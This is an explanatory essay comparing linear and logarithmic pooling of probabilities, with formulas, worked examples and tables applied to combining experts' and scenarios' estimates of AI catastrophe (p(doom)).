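# Averaging probabilities or averaging log-odds: how to combine scenarios into one estimate of AI catastrophe

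## What are the two ways of averaging probabilities?

Linear pooling and logarithmic pooling are two rules for combining several probabilities of the same event into one. Linear pooling averages the probabilities themselves. Logarithmic pooling converts each probability into log-odds, averages the log-odds and converts the result back into a probability. The log-odds scale stretches out the regions near 0% and 100%. The choice of rule makes little difference on most everyday questions, but it makes a large difference when some of the inputs are near those extremes, as some estimates of the risk from advanced AI are.

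"AI catastrophe" covers human extinction through AI and comparably grave outcomes, such as the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. People in the field often give their probability of such an outcome, informally called "p(doom)". Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include collapse or loss of control. Published estimates also cover different periods, such as the next decade or the whole century.

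Even allowing for that, the estimates differ enormously. Scribner reports 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at above 95%. At the other end, Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, put the risk below 0.01% in 2024, and Scribner quotes him as still thinking it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Specialists as a group fall in between but do not agree. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites a December 2024 survey of researchers in which a quarter of the answers were at or below 1%, the median was 10%, and the top quarter ranged from 25% to 100%.

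Each of these figures is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects something on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than a measured frequency. For example, someone whose probability for rain tomorrow is 20% regards 20 cents as the fair price of a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Shendruk thinks assigning such probabilities is worthless for AI. She calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and adds that pooling the answers only turns many baseless numbers into one baseless number. She is right that no average can supply evidence that its inputs lack. But a person who has to act under uncertainty, and who finds several accounts of the future credible, still needs an overall degree of belief and has to use some rule to derive it from the separate ones.

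A scenario is one account of how advanced AI will go, specific enough to have its own probability of catastrophe. A weight is the share that a scenario or forecaster receives in the average, and the weights sum to one. With four forecasters and no reason to prefer any of them, each gets a weight of one quarter. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews half a century of research on forecasts of quantities such as sales and growth, and finds that simple averages, which use equal weights, are hard to beat with more elaborate methods.

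### Odds, log-odds and the two formulas

Wang and colleagues trace the idea of combining estimates back at least to 1906, when Francis Galton visited a competition to guess the weight of an ox and found that the average of 787 guesses was very close to the true weight. Pounds were the obvious scale for averaging those guesses, but probabilities have at least two reasonable scales, and the average depends on which one you use.

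The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p). A probability of 75% gives odds of 0.75/0.25 = 3. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They range from minus infinity to plus infinity and are zero at a probability of 50%. An event and its complement have log-odds of the same size and opposite sign.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
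|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| 1% | 0.0101 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 0.111 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 6.91 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 9.21 |

Raising a probability from 50% to 90% adds 40 percentage points and increases the log-odds by 2.2. Raising it from 99.9% to 99.99% increases the log-odds slightly more, even though it adds less than a tenth of a percentage point.

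Take n probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ with weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ. The linear pool is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The logarithmic pool takes two steps:

L = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + w₂ ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ))

P = 1/(1 + e^(−L))

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so a shorter way to get the same answer is to multiply the odds together, each raised to the power of its weight. The result is the weighted geometric mean of the odds, O, and the pooled probability is O/(1 + O). For two inputs of equal weight, O is the square root of the product of the two odds.

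Suppose two inputs, 10% and 50%, have equal weight. The linear pool is 30%. Averaging the log-odds is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1/9 and 1. That mean is the square root of 1/9, or 1/3, which corresponds to a probability of 25%. The five-point difference between the two results would change few decisions.

If the inputs are 50% and 99.9%, the linear pool is about 75%. Averaging log-odds takes the geometric mean of the odds, 1 and 999, which is about 31.6. That converts to a probability of 31.6/32.6, or 96.9%. The linear pool leaves about a one-in-four chance that the event does not happen, while averaging log-odds leaves about one in thirty-three.

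This happens because log-odds rise in an almost straight line around 50%, where each percentage point adds about 0.04, but more steeply towards 0% and 100%. If the line were straight throughout, averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds would give the same answer. A small change in probability shifts the log-odds about 25 times as much at 99% as at 50%, and about 250 times as much at 99.9%, so extreme inputs affect an average of log-odds much more than an average of probabilities. For two equally weighted inputs between 20% and 80%, the two methods differ by at most about 2 percentage points. The largest possible gap is about 6 points for inputs between 10% and 90%, 24 for inputs between 1% and 99%, and 36 for inputs between 0.1% and 99.9%.

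The logarithmic rule breaks down when inputs are exactly 0% or 100%. An input of 0% has log-odds of minus infinity, so giving it any weight makes the combined estimate 0%. If one input is 0% and another is 100%, the formula is undefined. The linear rule works in both cases.

### Why the geometric mean needs rescaling

Some writers refer to the geometric mean of the probabilities and others to the geometric mean of the odds, but the two methods are the same if the geometric means of the probabilities are divided by their total. Pettigrew and Weisberg explain in *Geometric Pooling* that this division is needed because the plain geometric mean of two people's probabilities does not always yield a probability function.

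The geometric means of people's probabilities can add up to less than 100%. If one person gives catastrophe a 10% probability and another gives it 50%, the geometric mean is the square root of 0.1 × 0.5, or 22.4%. Their probabilities of no catastrophe are 90% and 50%, whose geometric mean is 67.1%. One of the two outcomes must happen, yet the pooled figures add up to only about 89%. A person who held those beliefs would sell a ticket paying a dollar on catastrophe for 22 cents and a ticket paying a dollar on no catastrophe for 67 cents, collect 89 cents, and then owe a dollar whatever happened. Philosophers call beliefs that permit such a sure loss incoherent.

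Dividing each figure by their sum repairs it: 22.4/89.4 is 25%, and 67.1/89.4 is 75%. That 25% is exactly what the odds gave. The match holds in general. The ratio of the two unscaled means is

√(p₁p₂) / √((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

which is the square root of the product of the two odds. Dividing both means by the same total leaves their ratio alone, so the rescaled probability has the geometric mean of the odds as its odds. Unequal weights and longer lists of inputs change nothing in the argument.

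Because the total used in the correction depends on the list of outcomes, so does the geometric pool, as Pettigrew and Weisberg stress. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction 40%, loss of control 10% and neither 50%, while a second gives 10%, 40% and 50%. Both forecasters put catastrophe at 50%, so linear and geometric pooling both give 50% when the only outcomes listed are catastrophe and no catastrophe. Pooling the three outcomes geometrically and then adding the two bad ones gives about 44%, whereas doing the same with linear pooling still gives 50%.

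Statisticians usually credit the linear rule to Mervyn Stone, who wrote about the "opinion pool" in 1961, though averaging itself is much older. The theory of the logarithmic rule came later, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. For the formal background to both rules, Pettigrew and Weisberg refer readers to a 1986 survey by Christian Genest and James Zidek.

### How to tell whether a probability was any good

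A single probability strictly between 0% and 100% is compatible with either outcome, so it can never be plainly wrong, but a long series of them can be. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster says 80% on a hundred occasions, she is calibrated at that level if the event happens on eighty of them. She is underconfident if it happens on ninety-five, because her probabilities were too close to 50%, and overconfident if it happens on sixty. The same terms apply to pooled probabilities. When some researchers think a pool is underconfident, they push its probabilities away from 50%, which is called extremizing.

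A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy. Wang and colleagues therefore name sharpness, meaning how concentrated the forecasts are, alongside calibration as something to consider when choosing a combination rule.

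Two common scores each reward both qualities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Both are penalties, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% gets a Brier score of 0.04 and a log score of 0.22 if the event happens, and scores of 0.64 and 1.61 if it does not.

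The Brier score and the log score treat confident mistakes differently. Someone who says 99.9% and turns out wrong gets a Brier score of 0.998, which rises only to 0.9998 at 99.99%. The log score rises from 6.9 to 9.2 and has no upper limit. The difference between 99.9% and 99.99% therefore barely affects the Brier score but clearly affects the log score, much as it affects a logarithmic pool far more than a linear one. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in time to use the result, so evidence about which pooling rule is more accurate has to come from other questions.

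### Two kinds of input

The formulas work on any list of probabilities, but whether the result means anything depends on what those probabilities represent. People who argue about pooling often have different kinds of inputs in mind.

Some inputs are forecasters' all-things-considered views. According to Scribner, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told CNN in August 2026 that he put the figure between 10% and 20%, and described all such numbers as gut feeling. In 2024 he had distinguished his own independent impression, which was above 50%, from his all-things-considered view, which was 10% to 20%. The latter already accounts for the benign possibilities and other people's disagreement. When two forecasters differ in views of this kind, each may know something the other does not, and a weight expresses how far to trust each of them. Pettigrew and Weisberg compare this to learning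 a doctor's opinion without seeing the test results behind it. They say that, strictly, one should treat the opinion as evidence and update on it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. But that requires prior probabilities for what the doctor would say in each case, which most people have never formed, so pooling serves as a substitute.

Other inputs are conditional on a scenario being true. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), describes a survey of experts in May and June 2026 that asked for probabilities in this form. The survey asked for the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years, which is a lower threshold than extinction. The median answer was 2% in a scenario of slow progress, where AI remains a capable assistant to human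 workers, and 10% in a scenario of rapid progress, where AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

The two figures are answers to different questions, and a single expert can consistently hold both, because each is conditional on something the other rules out. The weight on each is the probability that its scenario is the true one, not a measure of anyone's skill. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the slow and rapid scenarios were the only possibilities, each had a weight of one half, and both medians were one person's figures. Linear pooling would then give 6% and logarithmic pooling about 4.5%.

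It is often unclear whether a published probability is conditional. The title of Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states a conditional claim. A figure of 95% or more could be his probability that catastrophe happens, or his probability that it happens once somebody builds a superintelligent machine, which leaves out the chance that nobody builds one. This distinction strongly affects whether giving modest weight to a scenario in which catastrophe is unlikely should substantially lower a near-certain estimate.

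## How far can one benign scenario lower a near-certain estimate?

Suppose someone considers two scenarios for advanced AI, a grim one in which catastrophe is 99.9% likely and a benign one in which it is 5% likely. She gives the grim scenario a weight of 90% and the benign one a weight of 10%. Linear pooling puts her overall risk at 90.4%, and logarithmic pooling puts it at 99.7%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore about one in ten under the linear rule and about one in 374 under the logarithmic rule.

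### The ceiling on a linear pool

Call the risk in the grim scenario p, the risk in the benign scenario q, and the weight on the benign scenario w. The linear pool is

P = (1 − w)p + wq

Since p cannot be larger than 1, the pool cannot be larger than the value it takes when p = 1:

P ≤ (1 − w) + wq = 1 − w(1 − q)

In the example, the ceiling is 1 − 0.1 × 0.95, or 90.5%. When the probability of catastrophe in the grim scenario is 99.9%, the pooled estimate is already within a tenth of a percentage point of that ceiling, so raising that probability further makes almost no difference.

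When the scenarios are rival hypotheses and the weights are their probabilities, w(1 − q) is the chance that the benign scenario is true and we avoid catastrophe in it. Only arguments that the benign scenario is less likely or less safe can reduce that chance, however deadly the grim scenario would be.

The ceiling depends much more on the benign scenario's weight than on its exact risk. With a weight of 10%, the ceiling is 90% if the scenario carries no risk and 93% if it carries a 30% risk. If there are several benign scenarios, their reductions add up. For example, giving 5% weight to a scenario with a 5% risk and 5% to one with a 30% risk lowers the ceiling to about 91.8%.

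Rearranging the formula shows that someone with an overall estimate of P can give a benign scenario with risk q a weight of at most (1 − P)/(1 − q). If the overall estimate is 99%, a scenario with a 5% risk can have a weight of at most 1.05%. At 99.9%, the limit is about 0.105%. The formula does not determine what the weight should be, so it is not enough by itself to refute a near-certain estimate.

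### Why a logarithmic pool has no ceiling

With the weights as exponents on the odds, the logarithmic pool of the two scenarios has odds of

O = (p/(1 − p))^(1 − w) × (q/(1 − q))^w

As p approaches 1, the odds in the first bracket grow without limit, and so does any positive power of them. The second factor stays fixed and is above zero whenever q is. The pooled estimate therefore approaches 100% unless the benign scenario gets all the weight.

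In the example, the grim odds are 999, and raising them to the power 0.9 gives about 501. The benign odds are 1/19, and their tenth root is about 0.745. Multiplying the two gives pooled odds of about 373, or a probability of 99.7%. Odds of 19 to 1 against catastrophe are strong grounds for hope if the benign scenario is true, but with a weight of 10% they only reduce the pooled odds by about a quarter, from 501 to 373.

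The table keeps the grim scenario at 99.9% and the benign one at 5% and changes the weight.

| Weight on the benign scenario | Linear pool | Linear ceiling | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.95% | 99.05% | 99.89% |
| 5% | 95.16% | 95.25% | 99.84% |
| 10% | 90.41% | 90.50% | 99.73% |
| 20% | 80.92% | 81.00% | 99.29% |
| 50% | 52.45% | 52.50% | 87.88% |

At a weight of 1%, the two pools differ by less than one percentage point, but the linear pool leaves nearly ten times as much chance of avoiding catastrophe. Even at a weight of 20%, which reflects substantial doubt, the logarithmic pool is above 99%.

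The gap between the two pools widens as catastrophe becomes more certain in the grim scenario. Suppose the risk in that scenario rises from 99.9% to 99.9999%, while the benign scenario keeps its 5% risk and 10% weight. The linear pool's chance of avoiding catastrophe barely changes, from 9.59% to 9.50%. The logarithmic pool's chance falls from one in 374 to about one in 187,000. With equal weights, the same change raises the logarithmic pool's risk of catastrophe from 88% to 99.6%.

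### When averaging log-odds favours the benign scenario

Averaging log-odds does not always favour the near-certain estimate. When two inputs are on opposite sides of 50%, the result depends on each input's weight multiplied by the size of its log-odds. The pooled estimate falls on the same side of 50% as the input with the larger product.

With equal weights in the main example, the grim scenario has more influence on the logarithmic pool because its log-odds, 6.91, are farther from zero than the benign scenario's, −2.94. If the benign risk were 0.01% instead of 5%, its log-odds would be −9.21 and the logarithmic pool would fall to 24%, lower than the linear pool of 50%. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), a paper on logarithmic pooling, reverses the earlier example of 50% and 99.9% by pooling 50% and 0.1%, which gives about 3%.

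The smaller the benign scenario's weight, the lower its risk must be to bring the combined estimate down to 50%. At a weight of 10%, the grim scenario has nine times its weight, so the benign scenario's log-odds must be nine times as large in the opposite direction, at about −62. That corresponds to a risk near 10^−27. The required risk is about one in a trillion at a weight of 20% and 0.1% at equal weights.

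Those risks would bring the pool down to 50%. Even to bring the logarithmic pool below the linear one, a benign scenario with a weight of 10% would need a risk of about 3 × 10^−18 or less. It is hard to see what evidence about advanced AI could justify such a low number. Under the logarithmic rule, a benign scenario with an ordinary low risk, such as 5% or 1%, will therefore do little to lower a near-certain estimate unless its weight is large.

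### The floor on a linear pool

People do sometimes state tiny risks, however, and then the logarithmic rule can leave a grim scenario with almost no effect on the combined estimate. titotal (2024), in *[Draft] The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an invented character, Harriet, who cannot decide between three views of AI. She gives 5% to a view in which AI improves itself explosively and doom is almost certain. She gives 70% to a view in which progress is slow enough for warning signs to prompt safeguards, with a 1% risk. She gives the other 25% to the view that AI is in another hype cycle, with a risk of about one in a trillion.

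titotal averages the probabilities and gets 5.7%. The post gives no logarithmic result, and calculating one requires an exact figure for "almost certain". The table uses 99%.

| Scenario | Weight | Risk | Contribution to the linear pool | Contribution to the average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive progress | 5% | 99% | 4.95 points | +0.23 |
| Slow progress | 70% | 1% | 0.70 points | −3.22 |
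| Hype cycle | 25% | One in a trillion | Almost nothing | −6.91 |
| Pool | 100% | | 5.65% | −9.89, or 0.005% |

The linear answer is more than a thousand times the logarithmic one. Nearly all of it comes from the explosive scenario, even though Harriet thinks that scenario is probably false. A linear pool has a floor as well as a ceiling. If a scenario has weight v and risk r, the other scenarios can add to its contribution but never subtract from it, so

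P ≥ vr

For Harriet the floor is 0.05 × 0.99, or 4.95%, however safe the other two scenarios are. Likewise, if one of ten equally weighted forecasters is certain of catastrophe, the linear pool is at least 10%, even if the other nine consider it impossible. So anyone who uses the ceiling to argue against near-certain doom has to accept that a small weight on a grim scenario also rules out near-certain safety.

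The logarithmic pool has no such floor, and in Harriet's case it depends heavily on the one-in-a-trillion figure. Changing that figure to one in a million raises the logarithmic pool from 0.005% to 0.16%, a factor of about 30, while the linear pool hardly changes. Nobody has the evidence to tell a trillionth from a millionth here. Making catastrophe more certain in the explosive scenario has little effect by comparison, since that scenario's chance of a good outcome would have to be about 10^−88 to bring Harriet's logarithmic pool up to 50%.

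titotal is uneasy about the floor and offers a second story to show why. A journalist asks a cosmologist how likely it is that our universe is a simulation whose operators will shut it down. He has no idea, so he spreads his belief evenly over a hundred orders of magnitude. He gives a 1% chance that the risk is between 10^−100 and 10^−99, a 1% chance that it is between 10^−99 and 10^−98, and so on up to a 1% chance that it is between 10% and 100%. Averaging the probabilities gives about one in 230, and the cosmologist is appalled to see this in a headline. Averaging the log-odds gives about 10^−50, which is also his median.

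titotal thinks it would be crazy to take a drastic gamble on the strength of the one-in-230 figure, but presents the post as an abandoned draft and offers no solution. The floor formula suggests that the trouble lies in the cosmologist's inputs. Giving a 1% weight to a risk of at least 10% already commits him to an overall risk of at least one in a thousand. If he finds that absurd, he doesn't really believe the risk has a 1% chance of being that high, and he should lower that weight before averaging anything.

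### Inputs of exactly 0% or 100%

In the main example, setting the grim scenario to exactly 100% would raise the linear pool only to its maximum of 90.5%. Setting Harriet's hype-cycle view to zero would lower her linear pool by less than a trillionth. In a logarithmic pool, either change would make the result equal to that input, however small its weight.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the "veto effect" and lists its absence as a disadvantage of linear pooling. Whether a veto is desirable depends on where the zero comes from. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on forming beliefs under constraints, gives an example where a near-veto is useful. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing and gives it 0.04%, splitting the rest equally between the other two.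 A second expert does the same with the second bed. The monster is almost certainly under the third, and logarithmic pooling gives that bed about 95%. Linear pooling gives it only 50%, because each expert still gives nearly 50% to the bed the other checked.

The low numbers in that example are based on what each expert saw. Harriet's one in a trillion is a guess about how the world would work if one of her three views were true, and her other two views give no reason to accept it.

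Vetoes can also conflict, as when one source gives an outcome 0% and another gives it 100%. *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience* (Allard, Comunian and Renard, 2012) calls this a deadlock.

With three or more outcomes, a deadlock can happen even if no forecaster is certain which outcome will occur. Suppose the outcomes are extinction, loss of control and no catastrophe, and each of three forecasters rules out a different one. Every outcome then has a geometric mean of zero, so the means cannot be rescaled to sum to one. For this reason, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, define the logarithmic rule only for inputs that give every outcome a probability above zero.

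A common remedy is clipping, which replaces any input beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. Allard and his co-authors, for example, suggest keeping probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. Clipping avoids the deadlock, but it can change the logarithmic result a great deal. The next table combines a grim scenario at exactly 100% with a benign one at 5%, at equal weights, and changes only the upper limit.

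| Highest probability allowed | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 52.0% | 69.5% |
| 99.9% | 52.5% | 87.9% |
| 99.99% | 52.5% | 95.8% |
| 99.9999% | 52.5% | 99.6% |
| No limit | 52.5% | 100% |

Clipping gives the logarithmic pool a ceiling that depends on the chosen limit, the weight and the benign risk. The choice of limit also matters at the low end. Applying a lower limit of 0.1% to Harriet's three views raises the one in a trillion to one in a thousand, which raises her logarithmic pool from 0.005% to about 0.9%. Her linear pool rises by only 0.025 percentage points. Anyone who clips inputs before averaging log-odds is therefore judging how much certainty is credible, and should state the limit along with the result.

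## Why average probabilities when the scenarios are rival hypotheses?

When exactly one of several scenarios is true, the rules of probability already determine the overall risk, and they make it the linear pool. Call the scenarios S₁ to Sₙ. Catastrophe can happen in n ways that exclude one another: S₁ is true and catastrophe follows, S₂ is true and catastrophe follows, and so on. The probability of each way is the scenario's probability, wᵢ, times the risk if that scenario is true, pᵢ. Since no two can happen together, their probabilities add:

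P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Textbooks call this the law of total probability.

Suppose the grim scenario has a 99.9% risk and a weight of 90%, and the benign one has a 5% risk and a weight of 10%. Out of 10,000 equally likely futures, the grim scenario covers 9,000, and 8,991 of those end in catastrophe. The benign scenario covers the other 1,000, and 50 of those end in catastrophe. The total is 9,041 catastrophes, or 90.4%, which leaves 959 good outcomes. The logarithmic pool gives 99.7%, which would leave only about 27 good outcomes, although the inputs imply 950 in the benign scenario alone.

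Someone who accepted both those inputs and the logarithmic answer could make a pair of bets that is certain to lose money. She would pay 9.5 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the benign scenario is true and there is no catastrophe. She would also sell, for 0.27 cents, a ticket worth a dollar if there is no catastrophe, whichever scenario is true. Whenever she collects a dollar on the first ticket, she owes a dollar on the second, so she loses at least 9.2 cents whatever happens.

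Even people who prefer log-odds for most purposes accept averaging probabilities when the scenarios are rival hypotheses. Jaime Sevilla, a founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, recommends averaging log-odds by default but makes an exception for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. One of his examples is a pair of forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, one assuming it will come from methods like today's and the other assuming it will come from emulated minds. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who has worked on existential risk, thought it less than 1% likely that he would come to prefer averaging probabilities across the board, but he calls that method exactly right for someone who thinks one of the estimates is correct and doesn't know which. People still disagree about which inputs count as rivals. Sevilla's slogan is that averaging probabilities suits "hedgehogs",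 who reason from one big idea, while averaging log-odds suits "foxes", who have already weighed many.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

The rival hypotheses can be as simple as "this argument is sound" and "this argument is flawed". Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use that pair to correct reports on unlikely disasters. If a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, they point out, the figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. With X for the disaster and A for a sound argument, the law of total probability gives

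P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. A logarithmic pool of the same inputs would give about 1.014 in a billion, as if the possibility of a mistake hardly mattered.

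One in a thousand may be too low a chance that the report is flawed. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in the top journals, and a paper can contain a serious flaw without being retracted. They also discuss a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, which took about 30 steps to reach a risk below two in a billion per year. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to about 0.3%, far more than the risk it calculated. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety case. The case relied on the Earth's survival so far, but observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous such collisions are.

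The correction also lowers extremely high estimates, as Ord and colleagues note. Suppose someone has an argument that catastrophe is 99.9% likely. She is 95% sure the argument is sound, and would put the risk at 10% if it were not. Her overall estimate is 95.4%.

The 10% is easy to get wrong, because a flaw in an argument for catastrophe is not evidence of safety. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of a lottery. If your model of the lottery is wrong and the draw is rigged, you still have no more reason to think it is rigged for one ticket holder than for any other, so you go back to the probability you had before. Similarly, someone who would think catastrophe 80% likely without the argument should use 80% instead of 10% in the second term, which makes the overall estimate 98.9%.

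A second, independent argument can also restore some of the confidence. If each argument has a 95% chance of being sound, and either is enough by itself to make catastrophe 99.9% likely, there is only a 0.25% chance that both are unsound. If catastrophe is 10% likely in that case, the overall risk is 99.7%. Two arguments that share a premise restore less confidence, because one mistake can make both unsound.

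Ord and his co-authors also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and readers should take the report's one in a billion at face value, the combined estimate would be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### Dividing up the possibilities

Alex Mennen argues in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that averaging log-odds breaks the rule that the probabilities of exclusive outcomes must add up. In his example, exactly one of three events, A, B and C, will happen, and three experts disagree about which is most likely.

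| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Average of probabilities | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Average of log-odds | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 97.4% |

Several commenters replied that the three figures should be rescaled to sum to 100%, which gives one third each, as symmetry requires. Mennen answers that the probability of A then depends on which questions someone asked. The pool gives 32.5% if the experts are asked only whether A will happen, but 33.3% if they are also asked about B and C, even though nobody has learned anything about A.

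The extra questions also can't count as evidence for A, because they can never lower its probability. Someone who knew that asking them could only raise A should have raised it beforehand. To see why they can't lower it, suppose two forecasters give B the probabilities b₁ and b₂, and give C the probabilities c₁ and c₂. Before rescaling, the combined share of B and C is √(b₁b₂) + √(c₁c₂) if we pool them separately, and √((b₁ + c₁)(b₂ + c₂)) if we pool "B or C" as one outcome. Squaring both and cancelling the common terms leaves 2√(b₁c₂ × b₂c₁) from the first and b₁c₂ + b₂c₁ from the second. The first is never larger, because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. Dividing the alternatives to A therefore shrinks their combined share or leaves it unchanged, so A's probability after rescaling is never lower than it would be without the division.

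The discrepancy in the example is less than one percentage point. Sevilla at first conceded that it counts against log-odds, but later withdrew the concession, arguing that merging outcomes is not a natural operation in Bayesian reasoning. But "catastrophe" covers extinction, collapse and permanent loss of control, so giving it a single probability requires merging them.

The same problem affects scenarios, where it can be much larger. Suppose a grim scenario has a 99% risk, a milder one has a 10% risk, and each has a weight of one half. The linear pool is 54.5% and the logarithmic pool is about 77%. Then the person notices that the milder scenario covers two equally likely cases. The risk is 19.9% if governments fail to agree on safety rules and 0.1% if they succeed. The average is still 10%, so she has learned nothing new about the milder scenario as a whole. But if she enters the two cases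 separately, with a weight of one quarter each, the logarithmic pool falls to about 56%.

| How she lists the same beliefs | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 99% and 10% | 54.5% | 77% |
| 99%, with the milder scenario split into 19.9% and 0.1% | 54.5% | 56% |
| 99%, with the milder scenario split into 20% and 0% | 54.5% | 0% |
| 10%, with the grim scenario split into 99.9999% and 98.0001% | 54.5% | 97% |

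Someone who wanted a particular answer could get it from the logarithmic rule by choosing which scenario to split into more detailed ones. Splitting a scenario doesn't change the linear pool, because the parts together contribute exactly what the whole scenario did.

It is hard to say what level of detail would be the natural place to stop dividing AI scenarios, though a defender of log-odds might argue that one exists. The most detailed list possible would describe each future fully enough to settle whether catastrophe happens in it, so every risk on the list would be 0% or 100%. The linear pool would then equal the total weight of the catastrophic futures, while the logarithmic pool would be undefined.

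### How evidence changes the weights

Because each weight is the probability that a scenario is true, it has to change as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by how likely the evidence was under that scenario, then rescales the weights to sum to one. With two scenarios, odds make the calculation easier. A weight of 90% on the grim scenario is odds of 9 to 1. Evidence that is twice as likely under the grim scenario as under the benign one doubles the odds to 18 to 1, which raises the weight to 94.7%. If the risk of catastrophe is 99.9% under the grim scenario and 5% under the benign one, the overall estimate rises from 90.4% to 94.9%.

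The same arithmetic shows how much evidence would justify a more extreme estimate. To get from 90.4% to 99%, she would need evidence nearly 12 times as likely under the grim scenario as under the benign one. Evidence that is equally likely under both scenarios doesn't change the weights, however alarming it sounds.

Evidence can also change the risk within a scenario. A report of poor security at laboratories that handle dangerous viruses would raise the risk in a slow-progress scenario whose main danger is misuse, but it would barely change the probability that progress will be slow.

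Advocates of logarithmic pooling often cite external Bayesianity, the property that pooling before or after an agreed update gives the same answer. This property depends on the weights staying fixed, but if the weights are the probabilities of rival scenarios, they must change when the evidence favours one scenario.

### What the number is for

The philosopher Toby Ord, first author of *Probing the Improbable*, defends averaging probabilities with an example of a decision. You can choose either something worth 10 for certain or a gamble worth 500 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. One expert puts the chance of success at 10% and another at 0.1%. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.05%, so the gamble has an expected value of about 25 and you should take it. Averaging the log-odds gives about 1%, so the expected value is about 5 and you should refuse it.

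Ord then makes the second expert far more pessimistic, at one in a billion, and raises the prize to 500,000. If the first expert is right, the gamble is worth 50,000. If each expert has an even chance of being right, it is worth about 25,000. Under the logarithmic pool it is worth only about 5, so you would still take the certain 10, which Ord calls crazy.

Sevilla objects that the example assumes one expert is right and the other is mistaken. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, raises a similar worry about Ord's example of two surveyors, in which one gives a building a 50% chance of collapsing overnight and the other gives it a one in ten trillion chance. If the second surveyor were willing to bet heavily at those odds, Sempere would probably give the low figure a very high weight. Both objections have force when the inputs are people's considered views, but much less when the inputs are risks under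 rival scenarios, because then one scenario is true and the others are false.

Ord has another example, about estimating how long an institution will last, in which neither rule works. Two experts put the annual chance that it fails at 10% and 0.1%. With a constant annual risk p, the expected lifespan is 1/p years, so it is 10 years if the first expert is right and 1,000 if the second is. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected lifespan is 505 years, far longer than either pooled probability implies.

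| Method | Annual risk | Expected lifespan | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities, then project | 5.05% | 20 years | 0.6% |
| Average the log-odds, then project | 1.04% | 96 years | 35% |
| Project under each expert, then average | Changes over time | 505 years | 45% |

The 5.05% figure is right for the first year, but reusing it every year is a mistake, because each year the institution survives is evidence for the second expert. After ten years of survival, the weight on the first expert falls from 50% to 26%. The annual risk falls to 2.7% after ten years and about 0.15% after fifty.

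This matters for AI because published estimates cover different periods. To estimate the risk over a century from annual risks, one should convert each scenario's annual risk to a century risk before averaging.

A general formula covers both the gamble and the institution. Let f(p) be the quantity you care about when the probability is p. The single probability that gives the right average for that quantity is

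f⁻¹(w₁f(p₁) + w₂f(p₂) + … + wₙf(pₙ))

where f⁻¹ converts the quantity back into a probability. Mathematicians call this an f-mean. For the gamble, f(p) is 500p and the formula gives the ordinary average. For the lifespan, f(p) is 1/p and it gives the harmonic mean, which here is 0.198% a year. It gives the average of the log-odds only if the quantity rises in a straight line with the log-odds, and therefore without limit as the probability approaches 100%. The expected number of deaths in a catastrophe doesn't behave like that. It is simply proportional to the probability.

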